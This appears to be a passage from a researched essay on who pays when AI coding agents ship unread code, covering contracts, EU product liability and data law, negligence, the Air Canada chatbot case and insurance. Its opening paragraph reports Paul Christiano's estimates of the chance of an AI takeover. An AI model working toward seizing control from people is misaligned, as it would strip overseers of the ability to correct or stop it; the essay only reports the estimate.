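Christiano has estimated the likelihood of the loss of control that his essay describes. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, through takeover or other causes, at 46%. He called these figures best guesses and said they did not come from a calibrated model.

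## Who answers for the damage

Suppose the online shop also prints customers' photographs on mugs and stores the pictures in customer accounts. It rents the account software from a vendor. The vendor's coding agent, which runs on another company's model, writes an update, and the vendor releases it without anyone reading it. The update deletes 20,000 accounts, and the shop's last usable backup is four months old. Lost sales and repairs cost the shop $600,000, and some customers lose photographs they kept nowhere else.

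The agent can't owe anybody money, because the law treats it as a tool. That leaves the shop, the vendor and the model provider.

### What contracts shift

The shop can claim against the vendor under their contract, but it may not get much. Business software contracts often supply the program "as is" and limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous year. Under that limit, if the shop pays $24,000 a year, it recovers at most 4% of its loss. The vendor has probably accepted a similar limit from the model provider. Most of the loss stays with the shop, which had the least say in how the code was written.

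Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that these terms have hardly changed since people wrote and reviewed every line. It suggests that a vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to its test results and disclose how its agents built the program. No vendor had done so when the article appeared, partly because investors would see such a promise as extra liability. Buyers would also struggle to judge the disclosure, since no industry standard defines a good enough score.

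A limit on damages may not hold if the supplier was grossly negligent, meaning it fell far short of ordinary care. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the computer crashes of July 2024, which it says cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's claim of gross negligence proceed, without deciding whether it was true. Delta argues that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. A vendor could face the same argument if it releases code that nobody has read and that was poorly tested.

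### Defective software under EU law

The shop's customers have no contract with the vendor, but in the EU they may have a stronger claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

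A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so code isn't defective merely because no person read it. The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and an update that erases accounts would probably qualify. It must also presume one if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the customer shows that it is likely, and she can do this without explaining how the AI works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

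The vendor remains liable for faults caused by updates under its control, even if they arise after the original sale. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault with the most advanced knowledge available, although countries may restrict that defence. The defence doesn't depend on what the vendor's own staff knew, so the vendor can't use it just because they never read the code.

The model provider's liability is less clear. If its model runs inside the product, as it would in a refund agent, the model may be a defective component, and a customer could claim the full amount from either the provider or the product's maker. Here the model only wrote the code, and a tool that helps make a program isn't obviously part of that program. The directive also does not treat "mere source code" as a product. A customer could argue that the coding agent was itself a defective product, but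 the provider would reply that the vendor chose to release the code unread. The shop could be liable as a manufacturer if it had put its own name on the software or its own agents had written it.

Even a successful claim may bring in little. Only people can claim, not companies, so the shop can't claim its $600,000. A customer can recover the cost of restoring private photographs, but a wedding photographer can't claim for pictures she also used for work. Whether customers can claim for distress depends on national law. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent wrongly refuses.

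EU data protection law may help customers more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), accidentally destroying personal data is a breach, and the shop needs appropriate safeguards, including a way to restore the data. If the shop broke those rules, customers can claim for distress as well as financial loss, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be hard with a four-month-old backup.

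### Which countries are ready

The new directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 directive may still apply to a program launched in 2024, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. An update can bring an older program under the new rules if it substantially modifies the program, for example by changing its purpose in an unforeseen way and adding a new danger. A routine update that goes wrong might not be a substantial modification.

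Many countries are also late in putting the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that many countries will miss the deadline. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department still expected to meet the deadline. In a country that misses it, a customer generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone, though she may have a claim against the state.

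German law allows courts to order disclosure from companies that nobody has sued, including software suppliers. A customer could therefore seek the coding agent's records from the model provider, which may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

Britain has not yet decided whether to follow. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal of 8 October to treat software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

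### Duties to report and prepare

Two other EU laws require companies to act before or soon after something goes wrong, but neither is mainly about compensation.

| EU law | Main duty here | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report serious security problems in products | In force since 11 September; wider product rules follow in December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Control risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | Delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |

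According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a weakness is due within 14 days of a fix, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that these duties have begun.

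The vendor may not have to report the deleted accounts. According to TechTarget, vendors must report events that compromise sensitive data but not routine bugs, and an update that destroys data could be either. Software that works only as a website may also fall outside the Act. The wider rules could still help customers later, because a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

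The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident could qualify. The shop's account software would not, and neither would a coding agent just because a power company uses it to write programs. AI that decides claims for public benefits is also high-risk, and the duties for it start on the same delayed date. A water company or benefits office could use such a system for another year before these duties apply. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

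### Reasonable care when nobody read the code

Outside product liability, a claimant without a contract usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the shop may be able to claim only under its contract. The EU had planned to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), leaving these claims to national law.

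American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a defendant should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in 5,000 unread updates erases data and causes $2 million of damage, an expected loss of $400 per update. If an engineer can read an update for $50 and would catch a third of these faults, reading it prevents about $133 of damage on average, so the vendor should pay for it.

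Now suppose the vendor can spend $5 to test each update on a copy of the database, and the test catches nine faults in ten. The expected loss falls to $40, and reading the update would reduce it by only about another $13. On these figures, the vendor can reasonably release the update unread after testing it, but skipping both checks would be unreasonable. A court would have to estimate these figures, and the vendor may be the only party with the data.

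A software vendor can't excuse releasing code that no one has read by pointing out that its rivals do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few other owners supplied them.

Stanford Law School argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, and asks who is liable when nobody did. That question is difficult at a software factory like StrongDM's. But people still decide what the agent can access, which tests it must pass and whether to release its work in stages, and a court can judge those decisions even if nobody read the faulty line of code.

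To defend those decisions, the vendor needs records from before the failure that show the agent's purpose and permissions, the model version, the test results, who approved the release and when staff last restored a backup. Crowell & Moring similarly advises banks to keep records of approvals, interventions and the system's activity. It quotes the OCC's warning against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click". A log of an engineer approving 120 changes in an hour would prove that she spent an average of 30 seconds on each.

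Official advice may also influence what courts expect. Crowell & Moring cites a May 2026 advisory from New York's financial regulator saying that secure programming may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-written code before release. A claimant could use the advisory against a vendor that did none of the three, though it does not require a person to read every change.

### Decisions about people

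A company that gives customers wrong information can't easily blame its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

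The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$812.02 in total, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The ruling against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts. The airline relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. If the chatbot had misled 10,000 passengers in the same way and all of them had claimed, the damages would have come to about C$6.5 million. However, many people wouldn't start a legal case over C$650.

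Other laws restrict the decision itself. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions authorised by law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so adding a clerk who always follows the score would not avoid the rule.

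The EU's Platform Work Directive bans firing by algorithm for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that it also lets these workers get a human review of significant decisions and contest them. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. California also passed a law in 2026 on firing decisions that AI makes alone.

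These rules protect a worker only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree. A manager with 100 recommended dismissals and an hour to review them has 36 seconds for each.

### What insurers have done

Insurance could pay for damage that the vendor can't afford. Older business policies seldom mentioned AI, so they might cover an AI failure as they would any other mistake. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI.

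Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and damage to physical property. Those policies usually exclude lost electronic data anyway, so the vendor would need cyber insurance or a policy for professional mistakes. Reed Smith advises companies to check that such policies match the new EU directive, including its rules on lost data.

Some start-ups sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla began offering it in April 2025 through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It assesses an AI system first, and the policy can pay if the system's performance later falls well below its original level. AIUC launched in July 2025 to insure AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. Requiring an assessment or audit encourages testing. But a policy that pays only when performance falls might not cover a rare fault that was there from the start.

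According to Stanford Law School, no underwriting model, the method an insurer uses to price a risk, accounts for software that nobody reviewed. Even with a good model, correlated failures would be expensive to cover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

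If all 1,000 vendors rely on one model and fail together once a century, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to earn another $80 million a year. Each vendor's premium rises from a little over $10,000 to about $90,000, which few would pay for $1 million of cover. Insurers limit storm losses by covering houses in many regions, but companies in every region may use the same model.

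Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. The CrowdStrike failure cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%, according to Parametrix, a company that models such risks.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

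Suppose a vendor is worth $5 million, and its updates have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage across all its clients. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the vendor can't lose more than $5 million, so its own expected loss is $5,000. A $50,000 safeguard that halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $250,000 a year but the vendor's expected loss by only $2,500. A vendor that considers only its own liability won't buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

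Governments can require firms to carry insurance, as most do for drivers. An insurer that would have to pay the full $500 million has a reason to demand the safeguard, but it would also have to cope with many clients failing at once. The new EU directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable firms are insolvent, but it doesn't require them to.

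A large firm could pay more, but the law may not require it to. Much of the estimated $7 billion cost of Microsoft's November outage was probably lost time and business, which the EU directive doesn't cover. Microsoft's standard terms have offered credits against the monthly fee. Under those terms, a business that pays $2,000 a month would get a credit of about $1,000 for a 24-hour outage.

Physical harm may be easier to claim for in principle but hard to prove. A patient whose hospital cancelled an operation during the outage would have to show that the delay made her condition worse. People who lose benefits may not know that a computer made the decision. Compensation can take years, even from a government that can afford it. Australia agreed in September 2025 to pay Robodebt's victims another A$475 million, almost six years after it abandoned the method.
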